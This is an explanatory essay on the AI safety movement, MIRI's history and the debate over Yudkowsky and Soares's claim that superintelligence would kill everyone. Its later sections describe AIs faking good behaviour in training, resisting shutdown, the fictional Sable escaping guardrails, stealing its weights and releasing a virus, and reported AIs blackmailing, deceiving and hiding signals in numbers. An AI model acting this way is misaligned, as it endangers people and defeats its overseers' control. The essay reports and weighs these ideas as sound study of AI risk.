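# The range of views in the AI safety movement, and the role of Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI

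## What the AI safety movement is, and how MIRI helped to start it

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, organisations, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They agree that AI systems more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe, and that people can prevent it if they act in time. They agree on little else, and their approaches range from testing models inside frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) to campaigning for governments to stop those companies by treaty.

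Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher and writer, wants the treaty. In 2000 he founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. MIRI was among the first organisations to treat dangerous AI as a problem worth working on. It now takes one of the movement's most radical positions, calling for a halt, meaning an enforced worldwide stop to work towards superintelligence, with no fixed end date.

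The movement has its own vocabulary. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a machine that can do everything the human brain can, and *superintelligence* is an AI better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. *P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

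People often quote p(doom) figures to each other, but the figures are hard to compare. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, an Indian reprint of a September 2025 New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, gives an example. The reporter puts his own p(doom), the probability of an "AI catastrophe", between 5 and 10 per cent. When they first met, Yudkowsky said there was a 99.5 per cent chance that AI would kill the reporter. The two men clearly disagree, but it is impossible to say by exactly how much, because they were estimating different events and neither gave a date. Yudkowsky has since lost patience with the exercise and tells people to stop making up numbers.

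### Where the movement ends

Outsiders often confuse AI safety with AI ethics. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harm that existing systems do to people now, such as a hiring tool that scores women lower or a face-recognition error that gets an innocent man jailed. The two groups often want the same laws, such as requirements for outside audits, but they tend to resent each other because each suspects the other of drawing attention away from the real problem.

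Effective altruism is a movement about doing as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. *Empire of AI* (2025) describes its core calculation, expected value, which multiplies the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. In 2013 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, used it to argue that a graduate does more good by getting rich in a morally ambiguous job and giving the money away than by working for a charity. On his numbers, which the book calls arbitrary, the rich donor did forty times as much good. The same calculation leads many effective altruists to focus on AI, because a one per cent chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Effective altruists can still give all their money to other causes, such as malaria nets, and people can fear superintelligence without caring about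 effective altruism.

Another group, the rationalists, is a loose community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and tries to reason better. Its membership overlaps heavily with that of effective altruism, but rationalism is about how to think, while effective altruism is about how to help. Neither commits a person to any forecast about AI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI race, oversimplifies by describing one community whose members called themselves rationalists "or, in later years, effective altruists".

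Local opponents of data centres are sometimes allies of the movement, but most are concerned about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Moving a data centre to the next county can resolve those concerns for a town, but it doesn't address campaigners' worries about superintelligence.

Some people are harder to place, such as a safety researcher employed by a frontier developer. She counts as a member because she works to prevent catastrophic harm, and the definition doesn't require her method to succeed. Many campaigners would object that her work helps her employer build the thing she fears. Yudkowsky is a little kinder in DT Next. He calls some employees of Anthropic, a frontier developer, "noticeably better than the pack", but adds that this makes no difference and that the law should treat all the companies alike. The researcher's employer doesn't count as a member, because its main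 business is selling AI.

A protester who worries only about jobs is not part of the AI safety movement. Losing a livelihood is serious, but it isn't the sort of harm the movement exists to prevent, and retraining money or a robot tax might satisfy him. He would be part of the movement if he thought mass unemployment would permanently bring down the political order. Yudkowsky accepts that some present harms are real, but compares a demand that he concentrate on them to asking Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, to spend his career on the factory girls poisoned by radium paint.

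People most often misclassify the computer scientist who backs regulation but doubts extinction. The definition doesn't mention extinction, so if she wants rules because an AI model might help someone start a pandemic that kills millions, she is a member of the movement with a low p(doom). She isn't a member if the rules she wants are about privacy and copyright. The New York Times reporter thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in twenty or more, but he isn't a member because he writes about the problem and doesn't work on preventing it.

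### MIRI from 2000 to 2020

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago and left school after the eighth grade because of chronic illness. He taught himself computer science and joined the Extropians, an online group of futurists. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew him as a teenager, recalls in a profile of Yudkowsky that he expected AGI soon and seemed to think nobody else was clever enough to create it.

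In 2000 Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. Its purpose was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. In a history published in January 2024, MIRI wrote that the founders had assumed greater intelligence brings greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into how to make sure of that, he concluded that he had been completely wrong, because a mind can be very capable and want anything at all. Around 2003 the institute turned to what he then called "Friendly AI" and the field now calls alignment. For some years afterwards it still hoped to build a safe AI itself.

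The young institute had few researchers to recruit from, so from about 2006 to 2012 it tried to develop more. It ran the Singularity Summits, a conference series that began in 2006 in partnership with Stanford University and with money from the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky's detractors often bring up Thiel's support of the institute; the New Statesman (2025) does so in an essay that calls Yudkowsky "not a serious person". Yudkowsky meanwhile wrote hundreds of blog posts on reasoning, science and AI, at first on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and from February 2009 on his own community site, LessWrong. In 2010 he began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction that grew to more than 600,000 words. The New York Times reporter says he routinely meets employees of leading AI companies who admit, a bit sheepishly, that the book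 inspired their choice of career.

In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, one participant reminds Metz, who was then writing a book about AI, of his amazement that Yudkowsky had set out in the early 2000s to create a community of people alert to the dangers of AGI "and then actually did it". The same speaker contrasts Yudkowsky with Ray Kurzweil, a far more famous writer on the singularity, whose ideas did not catch on in the same way. Kurzweil's Singularity University bought the Summit from the institute in 2012, along with its name and web domain, and the institute became MIRI in January 2013.

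Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed Yudkowsky's proposals in the 2009 edition of their standard AI textbook, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on his work in *Superintelligence* (2014). This record helps explain the profile's remark that Yudkowsky "more or less invented" AI safety, though the remark somewhat overstates his role. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good had already described an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Yudkowsky's contribution was to turn the worry into an organised effort with readers, staff and donors.

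From 2013 MIRI's main work was a mathematical programme it called Agent Foundations, which aimed to understand what a reasoning, goal-directed system is in principle before anyone built a dangerous one. In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire, Yudkowsky and four others studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by betraying the other although both would gain from cooperating. In their version the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. One such program cooperates if, and only if, it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of it do cooperate, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Each copy can therefore prove that the other will cooperate, while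 a program that always betrays cannot exploit either of them.

Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" of 2016 addressed a more practical worry, that a machine which always picks the highest-scoring action will tend to find any flaw in the scoring. Her design takes a range of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. If a random ordinary action has an expected harm of c, the machine's expected harm is at most c/q, which is ten times the ordinary level when it draws from the top tenth. In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues had tried to specify a machine that would let its operators correct it or switch it off, but they found no design that met all their conditions.

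Donors gave MIRI more money as interest in AI risk grew. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, recommended grants to MIRI of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years. The second was the largest MIRI had received by then. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of it.

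MIRI's research was already in trouble when Buterin's gift arrived. In 2017 MIRI had started a second, more engineering-heavy programme, and kept most of the results private for fear of helping others to build superintelligence. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", and neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. In the discussion under MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, an employee, giving a personal view, called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk at the time" and said the later push was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. A critic in the same thread asked how MIRI could tell a success from a failure, and what each project had cost, which seems a fair question for an organisation that asks the public for money. The employee replied that MIRI tries many odd things with a small chance of working, and that donors who want a known product should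 give elsewhere.

### From alignment research to campaigning

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a LessWrong post that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed a clarification that the post's title and one of its answers were the joke. The clarification's writer could not see how "death with dignity" could be anybody's policy. DT Next is therefore not quite right to treat the post as a real change of course, in which Yudkowsky gave up on alignment and turned to helping people accept their fate.

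The despair was sincere, though. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply by a reader who disliked the framing, summarises the post's argument. Humanity is very likely doomed, because nobody has a plan for alignment that could plausibly work. People should therefore try to maximise the log odds of survival, and the way to do that is to think in terms of dying with dignity. Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. On that scale, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is worth about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent, because both roughly double the odds. So a person who thinks survival very unlikely still has a reason to work. The reader was willing to grant this but objected to the slogan as demotivating and depressing.

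Events in 2023 changed MIRI's course. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and it impressed MIRI's researchers more than some of them had expected. In a poll that autumn, which most of them answered, the median estimate was nine years until AGI. MIRI also found the public easier to talk to than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. When Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended a forum in the US Senate, Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone present for their p(doom).

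In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to hold back frontier AI for a very long time. MIRI still wrote that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed worse. Its later communications strategy states the objective without hedging, under the heading "Shut it Down". MIRI wants to persuade the major powers to end frontier development worldwide.

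One MIRI staff member disagreed and included a dissent in the announcement itself. The dissenter argued that research was MIRI's comparative advantage, and that governments and companies lacked technical work that could support safety standards. Philosophical appeals to the public, in the dissenter's view, would do less than evidence aimed at scientific advisers and the people who run the laboratories. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research. MIRI answered that research would not produce results soon enough unless policy first gave researchers some extra years.

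The change took most of 2024. Late that year, a member of the communications team wrote in a forum thread started by the user Roko that MIRI now had a technical governance team, which works on how governments could control AI development, as well as a communications team and some presence in Washington. American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity like MIRI may do. Alignment research continued, "though much less than before". According to an automatic summary of MIRI's 2024 year-end report, it had about two years of reserves, and it appealed for funds in 2025. MIRI publishes budget breakdowns only in some years, so its finances are harder for outsiders to describe than its teams. It is small compared with the companies it wants to stop.

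### Did Yudkowsky help to launch the companies he opposes?

An awkward story about Yudkowsky is that he helped to found the AI industry he wants to shut down. The evidence of his role is much better for DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, than for OpenAI.

In 2010 Demis Hassabis and two colleagues in Britain were seeking money to build AGI, when few investors were interested. Drawing on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, Metz and colleagues report that all three founders had a connection to Yudkowsky and that he introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year. He knew Thiel loved chess, and had himself once ranked second in the world among players under 14. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), becoming DeepMind's first major investors. Jaan Tallinn, another early donor to work on AI risk, invested in later rounds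 and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

The introduction and the investment are documented, but it's less clear how much they mattered. The LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, says that Thiel liked the company in 2010 partly because almost nobody else would back it, which suggests that another investor would have been hard to find. But by late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because the field had become too expensive and too mainstream. That same winter Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid against each other for the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and Google won at $44 million. Big companies were going to pay for this research with or without DeepMind. Yudkowsky may have brought that spending forward by a couple of years, but it's hard to see how he could have caused it.

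The evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the founding of OpenAI is a tweet by its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind to get funding and was "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced the tweet and read it as retaliation for Yudkowsky's criticism of people like Altman two months earlier. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, also relies on Altman's word for the claim about OpenAI.

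Altman was present when OpenAI was founded, so his account carries some weight. But he doesn't say what Yudkowsky did, and a chief executive under attack has an obvious interest in saying that his attacker started it all. Metz and colleagues' account of OpenAI's founding never mentions Yudkowsky. According to them, Elon Musk was already angry at losing DeepMind to Google when he quarrelled with Google's Larry Page in July 2015 over whether machines would replace humanity. Musk dined with Altman a few weeks later and helped to found a rival laboratory by the end of the year.

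Yudkowsky was indirectly connected to that dinner through Hassabis, who came from his circle. According to the same account, Musk first worried about superintelligent machines when Hassabis told him over lunch that they could follow humanity to Mars. On this reading, Altman's claim is roughly right about the influence of Yudkowsky's ideas but unproven about anything he did. Some LessWrong commenters add that Yudkowsky has little to regret, since the realistic alternative was AGI from a hedge fund or an ordinary technology giant, with founders who had never thought about the danger. That may be so, but Google still acquired DeepMind despite its founders' worries.

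### How the field outgrew MIRI

For most of the 2000s, people who wanted to work full-time on the dangers of AI had few options besides MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Russell opened a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Paul Christiano, one of LaVictoire's co-authors on the prisoner's dilemma paper, later worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. MIRI helped to set up a shared office for newer groups such as Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. MIRI says it often sends applicants there when they don't fit its own unusual research.

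The companies hired safety researchers too, and in 2021 about fifteen engineers and scientists left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Metz and colleagues write that it planned to build AI the way effective altruists thought it should be built, under very tight controls. Within two years of its founding, Amazon and Google had agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in it. This was commercial investment, not a safety budget, but it was far larger than MIRI's record grant of $7.7 million, and a young researcher choosing an employer would have noticed the difference.

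Most of these newcomers experiment on existing models, whereas MIRI began with mathematics about hypothetical agents. From 2013, MIRI hoped to get the wider alignment field off to a good start, but ten years later it judged that the field was "mostly working on topics orthogonal to the core difficulties". Researchers elsewhere could reply that MIRI's last big programme had failed, by its leaders' admission.

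MIRI also needed others to make its warning respectable. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's strategy update describes public statements by Hinton and by Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as pivotal in getting people to take the danger seriously. Both men were known for the research that produced modern AI, and neither had built his career at MIRI.

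## The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, and who in the movement rejects it

The scientists who signed the 2023 statement called extinction from AI a risk, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it will happen. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), they claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. *IABIED Book Review*, a post that weighs the book against its critics, quotes this claim as the book's thesis. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which makes the same case at length, is only slightly milder, calling human extinction "the expected outcome".

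The case comes down to five premises:

1. Companies can build a superintelligence, perhaps soon.
2. Training will not give it the goals its developers intend.
3. An AI with other goals would act against humans.
4. It would win.
5. Humanity would get no second try.

People inside the movement have disputed each of these five, though hardly anyone disputes them all. Two of the most detailed replies predate the book and answer "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky's 2022 list of more than forty numbered arguments. In June 2022, Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* listed 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. That August, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team, speaking for themselves and not for the company, rated Yudkowsky's arguments one by one in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). They acknowledged that people often agreed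 with an argument as Yudkowsky stated it but doubted that it added much to the danger, and that a single rating couldn't record both opinions.

### Can anyone build it soon?

In *The Problem*, MIRI says it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date in the book. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they base their forecast on three other claims: some company executives plan to build superintelligence and stand to make a great deal of money from it, AI systems may take over AI research and speed it up, and no law of physics prevents a silicon mind from surpassing a biological one.

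MIRI's reasons for expecting AI to surpass the human level come mostly from hardware and games. In about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. In three days, one of them, AlphaGo Zero, went from knowing nothing to beating everyone, without seeing any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A developer who wants a larger AI can connect more chips, whereas human brain size was limited by the birth canal, which evolution could widen only so far before it interfered with walking. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weaker evidence about science or politics than MIRI suggests, but the hardware arguments don't depend on Go.

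Few critics in the movement dispute this. Christiano expects AI to become "wildly superhuman" and sees no strong technical barrier near the human level. The idea that human ability is nothing special was also among the arguments DeepMind's raters agreed with most, although one rater added that progress need not come in a sudden jump.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for years, doubts that anyone will build general superintelligence. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* she bets that the leading laboratories will produce AIs that are superintelligent in some respects but far from superintelligent in general. She can therefore accept the title claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and still expect to live. MIRI also expects AIs to have a mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills at first, but thinks that stronger systems will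 exceed the human range, so they disagree about whether the mixture will last. Piper takes little comfort from her bet, because models keep improving on every available measure and the companies are spending billions trying to build general superintelligence.

### Would training give it the wrong goals?

To make a large language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, in a repetitive structure. A fairly simple algorithm then adjusts the weights over months as it processes trillions of words. Engineers can test the resulting model, but nobody can look at its weights and predict how it will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs are "grown, not crafted". They compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

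Their main evidence about goals is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, but it did not make those things what people want most. It gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which served the purpose well enough until the invention of foods such as ice cream and Doritos. They expect an AI trained to be helpful and honest to develop similarly, with desires that matched good behaviour during training but no longer match it in new surroundings.

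Christiano agrees that training an AI to get a high reward doesn't generally make it care about reward. He also agrees that, past some level of ability, an AI with almost any motive would behave well in training, because behaving well is how it keeps its influence. For example, an AI that wants to help would pass the same tests as one that wants something else but knows that its developers will alter it if it shows this.

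He rejects the comparison with evolution because developers can shape training deliberately, whereas nobody steered evolution. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks that if breeders had selected humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, people would quite probably show both traits across the whole current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully and continuously, it might not fail until humans were far more capable than they are today. Kraus similarly argues that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress and add a clever test, and no company that had to sell a useful product while obeying the law.

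Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in the book's online supplement that some historical comparisons make alignment look easier. They then list ways superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which do not copy themselves, improve themselves or outthink their owners. Kraus replies that this is just another analogy, and that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, whereas the precursors of superintelligence have so far been mostly harmless chat assistants.

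Breeding seems to be a better comparison than evolution, but Christiano's own concession shows a weakness in it. A sufficiently capable AI, unlike a dog, would know that it was being selected for friendliness and could pretend to be friendly. The breeder's advantage therefore depends on being able to see more than the AI's behaviour.

That is the hope behind interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained model. Yudkowsky claimed that developers cannot put particular inner properties into an AI or check for them. In 2022 two of DeepMind's raters mostly disagreed, because they thought interpretability might make this possible. A colleague agreed with Yudkowsky, at least for the tools of the time. In 2025 Kraus praised the field's progress but judged that modern chatbots were still fundamentally opaque. The optimists may still be right, though they can't yet point to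 a model that anyone understands well enough.

Piper says she was as uncertain after reading the book as before. Developers have failed to train chatbots to respond reliably to suicidal teenagers, but chatbots always answer four when asked for two plus two. She cannot tell whether training an AI not to kill everyone is more like the first case or the second.

MIRI blames the danger on more than haste. In a post published the month the book came out, MIRI (2025) asked readers to imagine a single project under tight international control, with all other frontier development banned. It wrote that by far the most likely result would still be that everyone dies. Many critics who fear a race between companies would disagree with MIRI on this.

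### Would it act against people?

Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI would "want" things the way the chess engine Stockfish wants to win. They don't predict that it would hate anyone. Stockfish protects its queen and sets traps because such moves lead to victory, and explaining them doesn't require supposing that it feels anything. They argue that an AI trained to succeed at long and difficult tasks would show the same persistence about whatever it had come to pursue.

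People would then die as a side effect. Piper says the AI might, for example, have another use for the oxygen in the atmosphere, run operations that produce too much heat, or want to stop anyone from building a competitor. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in his review that existing AIs have shown no malice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answered that the argument doesn't depend on malice, since people destroy many things they have nothing against, and even things they like, because those things are in the way.

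Piper's objection is more serious. She thinks the book depends on a premise it barely defends, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it long-term goals. In her opinion, most people who disagree with Yudkowsky intelligently imagine a much better ChatGPT that helps cure cancer when asked and has no goals otherwise, rather than a hostile machine that its builders outwit.

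DeepMind's raters had a technical version of this hope. They mostly agreed with Yudkowsky that corrigibility, the openness to correction that MIRI tried to specify in 2015, conflicts with reasoning purely about consequences. A machine that aims only to finish a task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't finish the task once it was off. But one rater denied that every capable AI tends towards such reasoning, and another thought developers could avoid building AIs that take it too far. Christiano adds that MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is little evidence about whether corrigibility is possible. He says society has put very little effort into the problem, and he thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

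MIRI's side answers that companies want AI "employees" that can work alone for a long time, because customers will pay for them. It adds that even a chatbot answering a hard question in a browser may have to plan its research, carry it out and recover from its errors. Piper concedes both points, and mentions an AI that modified a computer game for her without a mistake. DeepMind's team was writing before ChatGPT existed, and its hope of limiting how far AIs pursue goals is now harder to reconcile with what the industry sells. An AI without long-term goals may well be possible, but a company would have to choose to build it and then settle for it.

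### Would it win?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army and losing to weapons it could not have imagined. As one example of how a takeover might go, they tell a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable. It gets around its safety guardrails, steals a copy of its own weights and gains access to biological laboratories. It then releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that people turn to AI for cures. Eventually it improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves and covers the planet in power plants.

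Piper never found it implausible that a superintelligence could take over, because she has children. Her five-year-old can't work out how she knows who spilled the superglue, even when the glue is all over his hands. She thinks a plan to trap a superintelligence on a server would look much like a kindergarten class's plan to lock a parent in a room and eat ice cream. DeepMind's raters listed the ease of a takeover by an unaligned superintelligence among their points of greatest agreement with Yudkowsky. Christiano thinks humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if extremely powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere.

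Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about how the world gets to that point. In Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI that can invent nanotechnology appears in a world that otherwise looks like ours. Christiano considers this very unlikely, because somewhat weaker AIs would already have killed people in less exotic ways or transformed human research, including research on defence. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities while waiting for a chance to act. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, he argues, and that training would weed out any AI that held back.

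Kraus applies the same thought to Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the greatest open problem in mathematics. He finds it hard to believe, even in the present world, that its makers would do no real safety testing, that intelligence agencies would detect its advanced cyberattacks and blame human hackers, and that a plague would last for years without anyone suspecting an AI. He suggests cheap obstacles, such as having fast language models read everything a more powerful AI writes. A hostile AI, he adds, might also face billions of competent AI agents opposed to its takeover.

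Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to steer those other agents either, so the AIs could cooperate with one another and leave people out. Christiano had answered a version of this in 2022, arguing that developers needn't rely on an AI's loyalty if they can train it to find convincing objections to another AI's proposals and keep selecting the versions that do it best. Piper is more worried that people wouldn't follow a containment plan, even a brilliant one. She writes that the United States can't prevent the sale of its best chips to its main rival, and that people all over the world paste in text from AIs and run it on their own computers unsupervised.

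The objections seriously weaken the story of Sable, but they weaken the premise much less, since a superintelligence in the full sense probably would win. They leave open whether the first AI to try would be anywhere near that capable.

### Is there really no second try?

Engineers usually make dangerous technology safe by letting it fail and then fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work when the first serious failure kills everyone. They compare making superintelligence safe with three other tasks that leave little room for error: launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and defending computers against intelligent attackers. In reviewing the book, Adler focuses on the probes. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere on Earth, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because somebody failed to anticipate something about the real one. The lander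 cost more than a hundred million dollars, and nobody could bring it back for repairs.

Christiano listed this premise first among his disagreements with Yudkowsky. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first try that matters, which Christiano accepts, with the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments before then, which he thinks is false. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, measure how well they understand a network and work on open theoretical questions. But he worries that nothing forces them to, because a company can sell a profitable AI without having solved alignment, whereas it can't sell an aeroplane that doesn't fly. He concludes that the need to succeed on the first try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

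In 2022, DeepMind's raters were split over Yudkowsky's claim that many of the problems of superintelligence won't show up in weaker systems, and one rater predicted that researchers would get demonstrations of such problems. By 2025, Piper could list AIs that had tried to blackmail people or deceive them with complicated schemes, and one that had passed on its favourite animal to another AI through what looked like a plain sequence of numbers. So at least some of the problems did show up early, and researchers have learned from them. Yudkowsky and Soares have a point so far when they answer that seeing a problem is different from being able to fix it.

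Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, bases his whole case against the book on the period before superintelligence. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (Shlegeris, 2025), he is sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence made with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But he says Yudkowsky and Soares keep switching from that claim to the one in the book's title, which has no such conditions. The title's claim requires either that superintelligence arrives while the world still looks much as it does now, or that it arrives in a very different world and the differences don't help. Shlegeris thinks they believe the second, but he finds almost no argument for it in the book. He expects that by the time superintelligence arrives, powerful AI will have been around for a while and researchers will be much more used to AIs doing harmful things that nobody intended. He thinks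 those years offer many chances to reduce the risk.

The biggest of those chances may be using AI for alignment research. Christiano expects AIs to become good at suggesting ideas and finding faults in them well before they can take over. He thinks that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, it will also be greatly speeding up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would be too clever and too dangerous to trust. They also claim that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. To Christiano, this seems to conflict with experience, because in practically every field of research people can check an answer far more easily than they can produce it.

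He is right about most fields, but checking is easy there partly because people can test the work. An engineer can load a bridge until it bends. Nobody can safely test whether a proposed alignment method will keep an AI friendly once it has the power to act otherwise. If interpretability improves enough, researchers might check by looking inside the AI instead, so this dispute depends partly on the one about interpretability.

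Yudkowsky and Soares call the period when AIs are too weak to kill everyone "before", and the period when they are strong enough "after". Kraus can't see why they expect such a clean break between the two. If abilities grow smoothly, methods that work on one generation might carry over to the next. Defenders of the book answer with the example of a general whose president gives him one more soldier each day. The army grows smoothly, but the president still can't learn much from testing the general while he is too weak to stage a coup about what he would do once he was strong enough.

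A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that the two periods differ but asks whether the difference matters, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That seems to be the right question, and neither analogy settles it. Whether an AI is more like the general or the machine depends on whether it behaves well because it wants to or because it has to.

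### Multiplying the premises

A reader can estimate the probability of the argument's conclusion by giving each premise a probability and multiplying. The figures below are illustrative, and no one in the debate has proposed them. The last column leaves out the first premise because the book's title is only about what happens *if* somebody builds a superintelligence.

| Probability of each premise | All five true | Last four true, if someone builds it |
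|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 90% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13% |

Small differences in confidence about each step compound into a very large difference in the conclusion. Someone who gives every premise a 90 per cent chance of being true still ends up much less confident than Yudkowsky. Someone who finds each premise slightly more likely than not ends up with an 8 per cent chance of human extinction, which is frightening, but they would still expect humanity to survive.

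The multiplication works only if each figure is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true. It is easy to estimate the wrong probability. For example, someone thinking of every AI that might ever turn hostile could put the chance of such an AI beating humanity at 0.3, but the calculation should use her estimate for superintelligences with goals opposed to ours, which might be 0.95.

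It also counts only one route to disaster. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whose reaction Mowshowitz summarises, worries most about a superintelligence that does obey its owners, because he thinks it would be extremely destabilising at best. Shlegeris sees substantial risk from AIs much less capable than a superintelligence, and thinks people might hand them control, deliberately or not. For anyone who takes these possibilities seriously, the 8 per cent in the table is therefore a minimum for p(doom).

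Marcus makes a related criticism of the story of Sable. He says it depends on a series of improbable events, which are very unlikely to all happen. Mowshowitz replies that the AI in the story doesn't need every plan to succeed, because it has backups and tries many things at once. Having many plans can make success likely. If an AI has ten independent plans, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. But the plans might not be independent. If people notice the first failed attempt and shut down the data centres, the AI can't try the other nine. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who expects people to do that hasn't been paying attention.

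### What individual people estimate

Soares told an interviewer in October 2026 that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50 per cent. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, he hasn't paid into his pension for ten years. He also said that he doesn't think the catastrophe is inevitable. That is consistent with the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is a claim about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence. His estimate also takes into account the chance that nobody builds one within the decade. If he were 95 per cent sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and thought there was a 60 per cent chance of someone building one in that time, his estimate would be 57 per cent.

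| Who | Figure | What would happen | By when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, October 2026 | above 50% | AI causes human extinction | within 10 years | IBTimes UK |
| Geoffrey Hinton, to the Financial Times | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | within 20 years | MIRI |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | more than 50% | "the existential threat" | no date | MIRI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI kills one particular journalist | no date | Kraus |

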